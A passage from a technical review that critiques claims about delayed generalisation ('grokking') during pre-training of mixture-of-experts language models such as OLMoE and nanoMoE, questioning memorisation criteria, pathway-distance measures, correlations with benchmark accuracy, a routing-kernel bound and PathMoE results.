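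Muennighoff and colleagues shuffled OLMoE's corpus at the start of each pass. By step 5,000 the model had trained on about 0.5% of it, so it had probably not yet trained on most of the texts dated 5,000. It would have trained on half of them only if texts it had trained on were about 190 times as likely to meet the criterion as other texts. For the texts dated 125,000, the factor is about 7.

The loss on texts in the first group also stayed within 0.05 of its final value from step 5,000 onward, through trillions of further tokens. This fits formulaic or repetitive text, which a model can predict from simple patterns, better than text the model stored individually.

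Li and colleagues concede that loss can converge on unseen text but treat this as different from the ability to do new tasks. The distinction is reasonable, though it changes what the lag measures. If low loss on unseen text is already a form of generalisation, the lag is the time between generalising on next-token prediction and generalising on benchmark problems, and it need not involve memorisation.

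The problem is worse for the commonsense texts. Li and colleagues describe them as samples from OLMoE's training data, but took them from the books portion of Dolma, a public collection of text. Muennighoff and colleagues used Dolma's books to measure validation loss. Their table of training sources includes several parts of Dolma but no books, apart from the Wikibooks pages it groups with Wikipedia. The web pages in OLMoE's training data may include copies of some of the books. But if most of the texts were absent from that data, Li and colleagues counted up to a quarter of a mostly unseen sample as memorised.

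That accident suggests a useful control, which is to apply the same criterion to texts known to be outside the corpus. If these texts get memorisation dates as often as training texts do, the criterion measures how predictable a text is. OLMoE's code and data are public, so researchers should also be able to reconstruct the training order and compare texts the model had already trained on with texts of the same date that it hadn't.

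### Too few test items

Li and colleagues report using 10,000 test examples from a benchmark in each domain, but two of the benchmarks are far too small for this. HumanEval+ has 164 programming problems, and the college chemistry test in MMLU has 100 questions. They don't explain how they reached 10,000. Scoring many sampled answers to each problem could produce that many responses, but it wouldn't add any problems.

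Removing the top 10 per cent leaves about 148 programming problems and 90 chemistry questions. OLMoE answered 52 per cent of MMLU questions correctly even after Muennighoff and colleagues gave it full instruction and preference tuning. If about half of the 90 chemistry questions became stably correct, and their dates were spread evenly over nine checkpoints, each test group would contain five questions, and a single answer would move a group's score by 20 percentage points.

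The mathematics benchmark is large enough, but its problems may overlap with the tuning data. Li and colleagues tuned the mathematics checkpoints on MetaMathQA, a set of reworded and expanded problems with solutions. Both MetaMathQA and the DART-Math collection appear to derive from the training questions of the MATH benchmark. If so, the tuning exposed each checkpoint to variants of the problems it was then tested on, and a later rise in accuracy could mean that stronger checkpoints learn more from those variants. Applying Min-K%++ to the pre-trained model would not correct for this, because the exposure happens after pre-training.

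The answer format could also delay accuracy gains on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and college chemistry, because OLMoE learned that format only at roughly step 240,000. Light tuning may teach earlier checkpoints the format, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

### What the ablations cover

Li and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis with different settings. On the chemistry texts they varied ε, and also δ from 0.03 to 0.05. On common sense they raised the LoRA rank, which sets how much the tuning can change, from 32 to 64. They checked the pathway trends and their correlation with accuracy but did not recalculate the lag. They conclude that ε only shifts the point at which texts count as memorised. Any such shift changes the lag by the same amount if the test group stays the same.

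They also trained a second model, nanoMoE, which has 55 million parameters, on about 25 billion tokens of web text. Its benchmark scores came from the pre-trained checkpoints without any tuning, which rules out tuning as a source of doubt. But they used the model to recheck the pathway trends and report no pairs of training and test groups for it.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the LoRA tuning makes it unclear whether pre-training alone produced the reported dynamics. They also object that the study defines grokking through training loss, with no validation split. The second objection is more serious, because without comparable seen and unseen items, a lag between loss and accuracy could have many causes.

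### Delays in other models

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported a delay in ordinary pre-training. They trained a dense transformer with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and tested whether it could copy from its context. Each test input contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model passed if it produced the next 6 tokens of that sequence.

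In Lv and colleagues' study, training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion. They tested the same 500 inputs at every checkpoint without dropping any and averaged over three training runs, so the selection problem in the OLMoE study doesn't arise. They also didn't fine-tune the model.

The timing depended more on the number of updates than on the amount of text. Models with three different batch sizes all learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although the one with the largest batches had processed four times as many tokens as the one with the smallest. Regularising the model by randomly switching off 10 per cent of the attention weights during training made the surge come earlier, at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. Lv and colleagues see parallels with grokking in both results.

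It is less clear whether the delay runs from memorisation to generalisation. Training loss averages over every skill that helps to predict text, and copying strings of random tokens contributes little to it. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that loss doesn't fully capture when a particular ability saturates. For a closer comparison, they score how much the model benefits from context on its training data. This score stabilised after only about 1.85 billion tokens. But natural text rarely requires a model to find one exact 12-token match among 50 meaningless strings. The later surge may therefore reflect the model learning a harder version of the skill, with no earlier stage of memorisation.

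Muckatira and colleagues came closer to the design of the original grokking experiments. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested each checkpoint's grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

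They then searched the training text for the phrase that carries the contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version occurred word for word, the pair counted as exposed, and otherwise as unexposed. The lag is

lag = (first step with unexposed accuracy ≥ 80%) − (first step with exposed accuracy ≥ 80%)

If exposed pairs reach 80 per cent at step 500 and unexposed pairs at step 900, the lag is 400 steps. In the 60-million-parameter model, the lag ranged from 100 to 900 steps across five grammatical patterns and three training runs. To check whether an arbitrary split would produce a similar lag, Muckatira and colleagues randomly reassigned the pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. For each of the five patterns, the real lag was significantly longer than the lags from random splits in at least two runs.

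A sixth pattern met their other conditions but showed no lag, and they left it out of the main analysis. They also excluded patterns that the model learned very early, never learned well, or never generalised to unexposed pairs. The study therefore shows that delayed generalisation occurs, but not how common it is among BLiMP's 67 patterns.

Exposure might not cause the delay, either. Phrases that occur in a small training corpus tend to contain common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner even if it never trains on the exact phrase. Random reassignment doesn't control for word frequency, but matching exposed and unexposed pairs on it would. The exposure label also covers the whole training window, so a pair may be labelled exposed because of a phrase that the model encountered only after accuracy had risen.

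The delays in these studies differ hugely in length:

| Study | Earlier event | Later event | Gap in training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% accuracy on exposed phrases | 80% accuracy on unexposed phrases | about 10–90 million |
| Lv and colleagues | training loss levels off | copying accuracy surges | about 10 billion |
| Li and colleagues | selected texts reach a stable loss | selected test items become stable | about 0.5–2 trillion |

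The interval between two neighbouring public checkpoints of OLMoE is more than 200 times as long as the longest lag in the grammar study. That lag occurred while training loss was still falling smoothly, with no plateau beforehand. The small models are evidence that accuracy on unfamiliar items can trail accuracy on familiar ones during pre-training, but they can't confirm that OLMoE had a lag between different measures that was thousands of times longer.

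Some internal changes do take trillions of tokens. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracks sets of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, in the dense model OLMo-2-7B. The direct contribution of the heads that favour copying peaked at 9 billion tokens. Another set contributed almost nothing until 336 billion tokens and became strong only after 2.5 trillion. Some of OLMoE's benchmark gains may well depend on parts that form similarly late, but late formation alone doesn't show that the model had memorised anything first.

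## How pathways change after memorisation

The lag between loss and benchmark accuracy may result from how Li and colleagues grouped their data, but they also report a change inside the model. For texts from one domain that met the criterion for low-loss memorisation at the same step, they find that the average edit distance between the texts' sample pathways keeps falling after the loss has levelled off. They interpret this as a sign of shared computation and offer it as the explanation for the delayed gains in accuracy.

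### The rise and fall of pathway distance

Li and colleagues describe three stages. Early in pre-training, most texts follow nearly identical pathways, so the distance between pathways is low. The distance rises as the model memorises individual texts and their pathways diverge. After memorisation, it falls again as texts with related content converge on similar sequences of experts. For each domain, Li and colleagues plot the groups dated to steps 125,000 and 245,000 across the ten checkpoints. A separate set of plots shows pathway consistency for the groups dated to steps 490,000 and 615,000.

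| | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 520–550 | 0.32–0.44 |
| Code | 505–530 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Common sense | 480–580 | 0.24–0.32 |
| Chemistry | 520–580 | 0.26–0.34 |
| All domains | 525–555 | 0.31–0.35 |

(Approximate ranges of the plots' vertical scales, covering the whole training run.)

The early pathways were not nearly identical. Identical pathways have a distance of zero, and no average in these plots is much below 480. At a cut-off of 0.7, a pathway can list at most 720 experts, or 45 per layer. Even in a pathway of that length, 480 edits would change two-thirds of the content if the distance counts experts, and more than a fifth if it counts characters. The same paper's abstract describes the starting point as random pathways specific to each text, rather than as nearly identical ones.

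The plots are consistent with a modest rise and fall in edit distance. The distance varies by 25 to 30 edits in mathematics and code, or about 5 per cent, and by about 100 edits in common sense, or nearly a fifth. Most of the commonsense texts may have been absent from OLMoE's training data. If so, the pathways changed most for texts that the model had never trained on, which is harder to explain by memorisation.

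The timing of the fall is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues fit each group's trend line only from that group's memorisation date onwards. If the distance between all mathematics texts began to fall at step 100,000 for some general reason, every group's line would slope downwards from its date, and each fall would look like a result of memorisation. The two groups in each plot have memorisation dates only one checkpoint apart, so comparing them can't show whether the fall comes from memorisation or a general trend. A group with a memorisation date of step 735,000 would be more informative. If memorisation starts the convergence, that group's distance should hold steady or rise until step 735,000 and fall only after it.

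Some 75 to 80 per cent of the sampled texts never met the memorisation criterion during training, and Li and colleagues leave them out of the pathway analysis. These texts could serve as a comparison group. Suppose the distance within a memorised group falls from 550 to 530 edits while the distance between other texts in the domain falls from 560 to 545. Then 15 of the 20 edits reflect a general drift, and at most 5 are related to memorisation. The curve for all domains together doesn't show how much of the change comes from memorisation, because it is a fitted quadratic, which can bend only once regardless of the pattern in the data.

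### Early layers converge most

For the group dated 245,000, Li and colleagues also plot the distance at each of OLMoE's 16 layers. The distance is generally larger in early layers than in later ones. After memorisation, it falls most steeply in the early layers and less in deeper ones, and it rises in the last layer. Li and colleagues suggest that early layers settle on representations that suit all texts, while later layers keep some flexibility for particular tasks.

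Shared vocabulary is a simpler explanation for the convergence in the early layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing depends most on the word itself in the first layers, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's first layer settles last. The early layers therefore have the most routing left to change late in training. Much of that change is probably in how routers sort words, which could be enough to make texts with a shared vocabulary follow more similar pathways. Convergence in the middle layers would be better evidence of shared meaning, but the falls there were smaller.

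Part of the difference between layers may come from their different starting values. A fall from 16 to 13 edits is twice as large as a fall from 8 to 6.5, but both are reductions of 19 per cent. The early layers could have started higher because their routers spread weight over more experts, which makes each layer's entry longer. Percentage changes and the average number of experts in each entry would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for scale.

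The rise in the last layer is consistent with the finding that OLMoE's later layers route largely by the token the model is about to predict. As the predictions for two texts become more specific, their routes through the last layer could move apart even if the model processes both texts by the same method. The rise conflicts with the idea that generalisation brings pathways together in every layer, but an average over the whole pathway hides the rise because the falls in the other layers outweigh it.

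Li and colleagues also tried to find out which parameters drive the changes. They measured how much the size of the parameter vectors in routers, experts and attention layers changed between checkpoints, and how far those changes shrank from early to late training. The shrinkage score was 0.151 for routers, 0.083 for attention and 0.063 for experts. They conclude that routers adapt quickly and steer the model, while the experts evolve slowly.

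Parameter sizes alone can't show that the routers settled first, because a parameter vector can change direction while keeping the same length. If the routers did settle first, later changes in pathways would have to come largely from changes in the hidden states that reach them. One way to check is to feed hidden states from a late checkpoint into the routers of an earlier one. If the pathways still converge, later changes in the routers aren't necessary for that convergence.

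### The trend in pathway consistency

Li and colleagues report that pathway consistency also keeps improving after the loss has levelled off, meaning that each text passes more smoothly from one layer's experts to the next. However, either their formula or their interpretation contains a sign error, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

This measure changes more than distance does in relative terms. In mathematics it ranges from about 0.32 to 0.44, so the highest value is more than a third above the lowest. But Li and colleagues used early groups for one measure and later groups for the other, without explaining why, so the two sets of curves describe different texts. Nine memorisation dates in four domains could give up to 36 curves per measure, and they publish eight for each. The late groups also have few checkpoints. The group dated 615,000 has five, including the one used to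 date it.

The plots show pathways converging for one set of texts and routing supposedly becoming smoother for another, so they can't show that one process produces both trends. Applying both measures to the same groups of texts would test whether the trends occur together.

### Could the pathways simply have become shorter?

The distance could also fall because pathways became shorter, which would happen if routers concentrated their weight on fewer experts as training progressed. Li and colleagues ran several checks that are relevant to this explanation.

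In the chemistry analysis, the distance fell after memorisation at cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, most clearly at the later checkpoints. It also fell when the loss threshold and the stability margin that define memorisation were changed, so the chemistry trend doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting. The same checks aren't reported for the other domains.

However, a change of cut-off doesn't hold the length of the pathways constant over training. If routing becomes more concentrated, pathways will usually get shorter at all four cut-offs. The results also show how little concentration it would take:

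| Cut-off | Pathway distance | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 340–370 | 355 |
| 0.6 | 430–465 | 448 |
| 0.7 | 520–560 | 540 |
| 0.8 | 630–680 | 655 |

Each extra percentage point of routing weight adds roughly 9 to 12 edits. If the experts that once held 67 per cent of a text's weight came to hold 70 per cent, pathways would therefore stop sooner and the number of edits would fall by about 30, even if the texts still favoured the same experts.

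The weak correlation of 0.24 between routing entropy and distance doesn't rule out a shift that small, because it describes differences between pairs of texts rather than a change in the average over time. On average, a pair whose entropy is one standard deviation higher has a distance about 0.24 standard deviations higher.

If the distances between individual pairs have a standard deviation of 80 edits, and the relation between entropy and distance across pairs also holds over time, a drop of one standard deviation in average entropy would lower the average distance by about 19 edits. That is most of the range seen in mathematics or code. The pooled figure doesn't show whether average entropy dropped, because it mixes pairs from all the checkpoints. Entropy is also only a stand-in for length, because it depends on all 64 weights, whereas length depends on how soon the largest weights add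 up to the cut-off.

A normalised distance would test the explanation. Suppose two early pathways have 600 symbols each and are 550 edits apart, which gives a normalised distance of 0.92. If the later pathways have 570 symbols each and are 522 edits apart, the raw distance has fallen by 28 but the normalised distance is still 0.92, so the pathways have become shorter but no more alike. If the later pathways still have 600 symbols each and are 522 edits apart, the normalised distance has fallen to 0.87, so the pathways have become more alike.

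A still simpler measure would keep exactly eight experts per layer for each text and count how many two texts share. The number of experts would then be fixed, their order wouldn't affect the result, and the baseline would be one expert shared by chance.

The strongest evidence against the length explanation comes from pairs of texts in different domains. Li and colleagues measured the distance between mathematics and code texts at the same ten checkpoints and found that it rose and fell irregularly, with no steady decline. If routing had become more concentrated in general and shortened every pathway, this distance should have fallen too.

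How much the result rules out depends on whether the cross-domain pairs came from memorised groups or from all the sampled texts, which the paper doesn't specify. If they came from all the texts, the two analyses differ in selection as well as in domain, and pathways could have become shorter only in the memorised groups. A matched test would take mathematics and code texts dated to the same step and compare their distances within and across the two domains. The result also covers only one of six possible pairs of domains, mathematics and code.

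The cross-domain distances lie between about 515 and 545, which overlaps the ranges for pairs of mathematics texts (520–550) and pairs of code texts (505–530). A mathematics text was therefore about as far from a code text as from another mathematics text. If texts in one domain shared a substantial pathway that other texts didn't use, distances within that domain should be clearly lower than distances across domains. Most of the distance may come from something largely unrelated to content, such as rank order.

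The irregular movement also suggests how large the background noise is. The cross-domain average showed no trend but varied over a range of about 30 edits, as wide as the full range of the mathematics curves. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for either. Running the analysis on many more of OLMoE's 244 public checkpoints would show whether the decline within domains is larger than ordinary fluctuation.

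### The small-model replication

To check that the result wasn't specific to OLMoE, Li and colleagues repeated the pathway analysis on nanoMoE, their 55-million-parameter model. They drew 10,000 random texts from its web training data and kept the 7,857 that another language model classified as related to commonsense reasoning, so this domain makes up most of the sample. They then followed these texts through ten checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart.

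Both measures moved in the same direction as in OLMoE. Pathway distance fell after memorisation in the groups dated 30,000 and 45,000, and consistency rose in the groups dated 30,000 and 35,000. Because the model, data and training code were all different, a quirk of OLMoE's training run is a less likely explanation.

The changes are small, though, with the overall average distance staying between about 9.3 and 9.6, a range of about a third of one edit, during the whole run. The group dated 45,000 has only two checkpoints from that date onwards, at steps 45,000 and 50,000, so its falling trend is based on just those two. The replication also has no cross-domain comparison and does not report pathway length, so shorter pathways remain a possible explanation in both models.

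Li and colleagues tested nanoMoE on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Across checkpoints, the correlation with accuracy was between −0.81 and −1.00 for distance and between 0.88 and 1.00 for consistency. Training loss correlated less strongly with accuracy in most cases, although its moving average had a slightly stronger linear correlation than distance on one benchmark, OpenBookQA (−0.87 against −0.84).

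### Pathways as a monitor of generalisation

These correlations support a practical proposal. Testing a checkpoint properly means tuning it to follow instructions and then running benchmarks. Pathway measures need only training texts and a single pass through the model for each one. Li and colleagues therefore propose them as an almost free way to monitor generalisation during pre-training. For OLMoE, they report these Pearson correlations with benchmark accuracy:

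| | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Training loss (moving average) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Loss should fall as accuracy rises, so a helpful loss measure would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. None of these measures does, and several have a positive one. At first glance, the pathway measures seem far better.

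Each correlation rests on very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues excluded those from before accuracy in the domain began its sustained rise, and they don't state in the published paper how many remained. In the preprint, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) give the number for one plot, which they describe as a linear regression on five checkpoints.

The rank correlations suggest a similar number for the whole table. If n checkpoints are in perfect order except that two have tied accuracy, Spearman's coefficient equals

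ρ = √(1 − 6 / (n³ − n))

which gives 0.9487 for four checkpoints, 0.9747 for five and 0.9856 for six. The reported values for pathway consistency are 0.9487 in mathematics and chemistry, 0.9747 in common sense and 0.9856 in code. It is an inference, but the match to four decimal places is hard to explain otherwise. Five checkpoints with two tied pairs would also give 0.9487, so the true number may be five in every domain except code.

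For code, the rank correlations for the losses are consistent with five checkpoints, and those for the pathway measures with six. The losses and pathway measures may therefore have been computed on different checkpoints, which would make comparing them unfair. For nanoMoE, the analysis probably used only five of the ten checkpoints, because every rank correlation is a multiple of 0.1, as it must be with five untied checkpoints, and ten can't produce a coefficient of 0.8 or 0.9.

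The regression plot also disagrees with the table on the pathway measures. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained (R²) is the square of the Pearson correlation. For all three loss measures, the plotted R² matches the commonsense column of the table exactly. For the pathway measures, it is 0.91 and 0.89, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.94, but the table gives 0.98 for both. Li and colleagues may have used a different cut-off for the plot, since its pathway distances are 680 to 690 once the apparently swapped labels are corrected. This range spans only about 1.5 per cent, which is very narrow for a monitor to work with.

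With so few checkpoints, a high correlation is easy to get. Accuracy rose throughout the stretch that Li and colleagues selected, so any quantity that drifted steadily would correlate strongly with it. For example, accuracies of 40, 46, 49, 55 and 57 per cent at five evenly spaced checkpoints have a correlation of 0.99 with the numbers 1 to 5. The training step number would correlate with accuracy as strongly as either pathway measure does, and using it requires no analysis of the model.

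The proposal therefore needs training step as a baseline, which the paper doesn't include. Training and validation loss are weaker baselines over this stretch of training. In the commonsense regression, validation loss ranged only from about 2.695 to 2.700, so it had almost no trend to correlate with anything. The training loss appears noisy, which would explain why its moving average usually correlates more strongly. Both losses may still track progress well over a full run.

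To test whether pathway distance adds information, researchers could remove the trend over training. They could check whether unusually large falls in distance between checkpoints coincide with unusually large gains in accuracy, rather than correlating the levels. Five checkpoints provide only four such changes, but OLMoE's public checkpoints would provide more than a hundred. A stronger test would compare several models at the same training step. If the model with the lowest pathway distance usually had the highest accuracy, developers could use pathway distance to compare models that the step count doesn't distinguish.

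The measure is also hard to use while a model is still training. The criterion for memorisation compares a text's loss with its loss at the final checkpoint, which doesn't exist yet. A developer could use the latest checkpoint instead, but the group of memorised texts would then keep changing, and that alone could change the average distance. Li and colleagues also used benchmark accuracy to decide where the correlation analysis should begin, so a developer without benchmark results wouldn't know when to start trusting the measure.

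That starting point matters because distance rises and then falls during training. It is reportedly low in a barely trained model, before the model can do the benchmark tasks, and low again after the model has generalised. A single reading of 530 could therefore come from either side of the peak. Even a falling distance is only useful if the peak has passed for good, and the irregular movement between checkpoints would make a peak hard to recognise at the time.

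Pathway distance might still be a useful diagnostic, since it takes little compute to measure and doesn't require labelled answers. But the current evidence is that two quantities drifted steadily over about five checkpoints of one large model and five of a small one, which isn't enough to justify replacing benchmark tests with pathway distance.

### Domains are already separate at the first checkpoint

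Li and colleagues' pathway study and Zhou and colleagues' neuron study both start at OLMoE's checkpoint for step 5,000, after about 20 billion tokens, but describe it very differently. In the pathway study, most texts still take nearly the same route, and related texts develop shared structure after memorisation. In the neuron study, texts from one domain already rely on many of the same neurons, and overlap within domains exceeds overlap across domains by as much as it ever does in pre-training.

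The two results are partly compatible because they concern different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues combined 64 documents before ranking the neurons, which averages out most of the peculiarities of single texts, so their overlap shows whether medicine as a whole uses different neurons from code. Li and colleagues compare individual texts. Even if the gap between domains is stable, two chemistry pages that draw on the same pool of chemistry neurons from the beginning could still become more alike in their routing later, as the model learns to treat their particular topics in the same way.

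But the neuron results conflict with the claim that most texts take nearly identical routes early on, if that claim extends across domains. Domains using different neurons inside the same experts doesn't fully explain the results in OLMoE. From the first checkpoint onwards, most domain-exclusive neurons were in experts that held a disproportionate number of them. In the finished model, these experts also received a larger share of tokens from their own domain than from the others, by 13.5 percentage points on average. Zhou and colleagues don't report this figure for step 5,000, but routing had probably begun to differ between domains by then.

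The neuron results also make it harder to attribute shared structure within a domain to memorisation. At step 5,000, most of the texts that Li and colleagues followed had not yet met their criterion for memorisation. The difference between medicine and code in the neurons, whether it reflects learning or simply vocabulary, existed before the convergence of pathways that is supposed to mark the start of shared computation.

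If texts in a domain later converged strongly, two separate samples of 64 documents from that domain should agree more closely on which neurons matter. Overlap within a domain rose only slightly, from 70.5 per cent at the first checkpoint to 74.3 per cent in the final instruction-tuned model. Overlap between domains rose by almost as much, from 20.8 to 23.7 per cent, whereas Li and colleagues describe a convergence confined to related texts. Pooling 64 documents could hide some convergence between individual texts, and part of the rise may come from tuning after pre-training.

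On average, neuron sets overlap more than three times as much within a domain as between domains, but edit distances between pathways barely distinguish mathematics from code. Researchers could resolve this disagreement by computing both measures for the same pairs of individual texts at the same checkpoints. If neuron overlap within a domain increased after memorisation, but did not increase in matched texts that never met the memorisation criterion, the evidence for convergence would no longer depend on edit distance, which is very sensitive to length and rank order.

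## Whether shared pathways cause better generalisation

Pathways could converge as a model learns to generalise without helping it do so. A model that gets better at mathematics changes in many ways, so a correlation between pathway measures and accuracy doesn't show whether the pathways caused the improvement or were a by-product. Researchers have looked for evidence of a causal role through theory, by training models whose design constrains their paths, and by changing the routing of a trained model and checking its answers.

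### A bound based on routing

Li and colleagues offer a theorem about a simplified MoE model with one layer. They start by defining the similarity of two inputs x and x′, which they call the routing kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ gⱼ(x) gⱼ(x′) Kⱼ(x, x′), summed over all experts

Here gⱼ is the routing weight of expert j, and Kⱼ is the expert's neural tangent kernel. Kⱼ is large when small changes to the expert's parameters that alter its output for one input have a similar effect on its output for the other. Two inputs therefore count as similar when they use the same experts and Kⱼ is large for those experts.

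Suppose a layer has two experts that treat all inputs alike, so Kⱼ is always 1. Two texts with routing weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) have a similarity of 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. If the second text's weights were (0.1, 0.9), the similarity would be 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34.

For n training inputs, H is the n × n matrix of their similarities. The bound is

error ≤ C₁ (λ²/n) yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y + C₂ σ² [d + log(1/q)] / n

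d = Tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹)

where y is the list of training labels, σ² is the variance of the noise in them, and λ is the strength of a penalty on changes to the experts' parameters. I is the identity matrix, q is the probability that the bound fails, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the router and the experts. The error is the average squared difference between the model's output and the true value. The term with C₁ is the bias, the error that comes from the model being too rigid to fit the labels. The term with C₂ is mostly variance, the error that comes from fitting noise.

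The effective dimension d is roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. It equals the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over the eigenvalues μ of H, each of which measures the strength of one pattern. A pattern adds almost 1 to the sum if its eigenvalue is much larger than λ, and almost 0 if it is much smaller.

With 100 inputs and λ = 1, if no two inputs share anything, H is the identity matrix. All 100 eigenvalues are 1, so d is 100 × 1/2 = 50. If all the inputs use the same experts in the same way, every entry of H is 1. That matrix has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of zero, so d is 100/101, or about 0.99, and the variance is about 50 times smaller.

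Whether the total error falls depends on the labels. In the table below, the noise variance and both constants are 1, and the labels are +1 and −1. The table omits the term with log(1/q), which is the same in every row.

| Which inputs share experts | d | Variance | Bias if all labels are +1 | Bias if half are +1 and half −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Those in the same half | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
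| All | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

If half the inputs need the opposite answer, sharing experts across all of them raises the total error from 0.75 to 1.01, because the model can then fit only one answer. Sharing only within each half lowers it to about 0.02. Li and colleagues argue that a collapse in effective dimension triggers better generalisation, but the collapse is only guaranteed to lower the variance. It helps overall when the inputs that come to share experts also need similar treatment.

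A model can also have a low effective dimension without structured pathways. If every input spread its weight evenly over 16 experts that treat all inputs alike, the routing would do nothing useful, yet each entry of H would be 1/16 and d would be 0.86, lower than in any row of the table. Li and colleagues describe OLMoE's earliest pathways as nearly identical, so even a barely trained model could have a very low effective dimension.

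### From the theorem to OLMoE

The proof also seems to have a gap. Its bias and variance terms match the standard formulas for ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large parameters) when the error is measured at the training inputs, but generalisation concerns new inputs. Suppose that no two inputs, including new ones, share anything, and that the labels have no noise. The model then learns nothing about a new input, so if the true values are +1 or −1, its squared error there is 1. With λ = 0.01, the bias term is only about 0.0001 times C₁, so the bound would hold only if C₁ were at least about 10,000. A smaller λ would require an even larger C₁, yet Li and colleagues describe C₁ as depending only on properties of the router and experts.

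Even with a repaired proof, the theorem's assumptions would rule out most of what happens in OLMoE. The theorem covers one layer, while a pathway runs through 16. It assumes that the experts stay close to their random starting values, but Zhou and colleagues found that the importance ranking of OLMoE's neurons changed greatly during pre-training. Most importantly, it assumes a frozen router. It can therefore compare two models with different fixed routers, but the claim about grokking concerns one model whose routing changes while its experts learn.

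Li and colleagues also ran a small synthetic test on a one-layer model with 16 experts. The data were 200 samples of 100 numbers each, drawn from Gaussian clusters and split into training and validation sets. They froze a random router, trained only the experts, and repeated this with different random routers. Runs with a higher average edit distance between routes also had a higher effective dimension, a correlation they describe as strong.

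The correlation is partly built in, since both quantities depend on the same routing weights. If inputs use different experts, their lists of experts differ and their similarities in H shrink. To test the causal claim, one would plot either quantity against validation error, which the reported comparison omits.

### Sharing routers between layers

A more direct approach is to train models with different routing designs. Gu and colleagues at Apple developed PathMoE, in which each block of consecutive layers shares one router. With blocks of four, a 24-layer model has six routers instead of 24. Each layer keeps its own experts and applies the shared router to the token's current state. That state usually changes gradually, so a token that goes to expert 5 in one layer will often go to expert 5 in the next, although nothing forces it to. The aim is to concentrate tokens on fewer paths so that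 each path gets more training.

The main comparison used models with 0.9 billion parameters, of which 0.37 billion were active. Each layer had 16 experts and activated four per token. Gu and colleagues trained every model for 400,000 steps on a web corpus of 100 billion tokens and tested it on eight benchmarks and about 7 million tokens of held-out text.

| Routing | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
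|---|---|---|
| Separate router in each layer | 47.53 | 12.91 |
| Separate random routers, never trained | 45.12 | 16.14 |
| One router for all 24 layers | 48.40 | 12.92 |
| One router per block of eight | 48.89 | 12.53 |
| One router per block of four | 49.62 | 12.29 |
| One routing decision per block of eight | 47.74 | 13.34 |
| X-MoE: separate routers, compressed input | 48.44 | 13.21 |

Blocks of four were 2.09 points more accurate than separate routers. Their perplexity was also lower, equivalent to a drop of about 0.05 in loss. Training speed and memory use were nearly the same, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

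The other rows don't consistently support the idea that fewer paths are better. In the model with one decision per block, a token keeps the same expert numbers for eight layers. This constrains paths much more tightly than a shared router does, but perplexity was worse than with separate routers. X-MoE doesn't constrain paths across layers, and its accuracy was 0.91 points higher than the ordinary model's even though its perplexity was worse. Average accuracy on these benchmarks can evidently change by almost a point for reasons unrelated to paths.

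Gu and colleagues compared shared and separate routers in 16-billion-parameter models on twelve benchmarks. Sharing raised average accuracy from 48.39 to 50.34 per cent and improved scores on ten of the twelve. The largest gains were 5.73 points on CommonsenseQA and 5.09 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy fell by 0.73 points on TriviaQA, which asks for individual facts, and by 0.51 on SocialIQA, which concerns social situations. The TriviaQA loss is only a hint that shared paths help with general rules but make single items harder to store, because the loss is small and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose by 0.37 points.

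### Training with only a few paths

Gu and colleagues also restricted the number of paths directly. They trained PathMoE for 5,000 steps, 1.25 per cent of the full run, and listed the most frequent paths. They then continued training with routing limited to the top 10, 100 or 500 paths.

| Paths allowed | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.22 |
| 100 | 48.18 |
| 500 | 48.86 |
| No limit | 48.71 |

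They conclude that the model naturally concentrates on a moderate number of specialised paths. The experiment shows only that 500 paths are enough for these benchmarks if the experts can adapt to the limit during training. Without the limit, PathMoE with blocks of four used more than 5 million different paths in a sample of 7.18 million tokens.

The result is also evidence against concentration as the cause of PathMoE's advantage. Five hundred paths can have an entropy of at most 9 bits, compared with the 21.14 bits measured for PathMoE with blocks of four. If that model's one-bit reduction from ordinary routing had caused its two-point gain, removing another 12 bits should have had a visible effect, but accuracy rose by only 0.15 points. The benefit might level off below 21 bits, but the shared router may also help in a way largely unrelated to the number of paths.

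### Other explanations for PathMoE's gains

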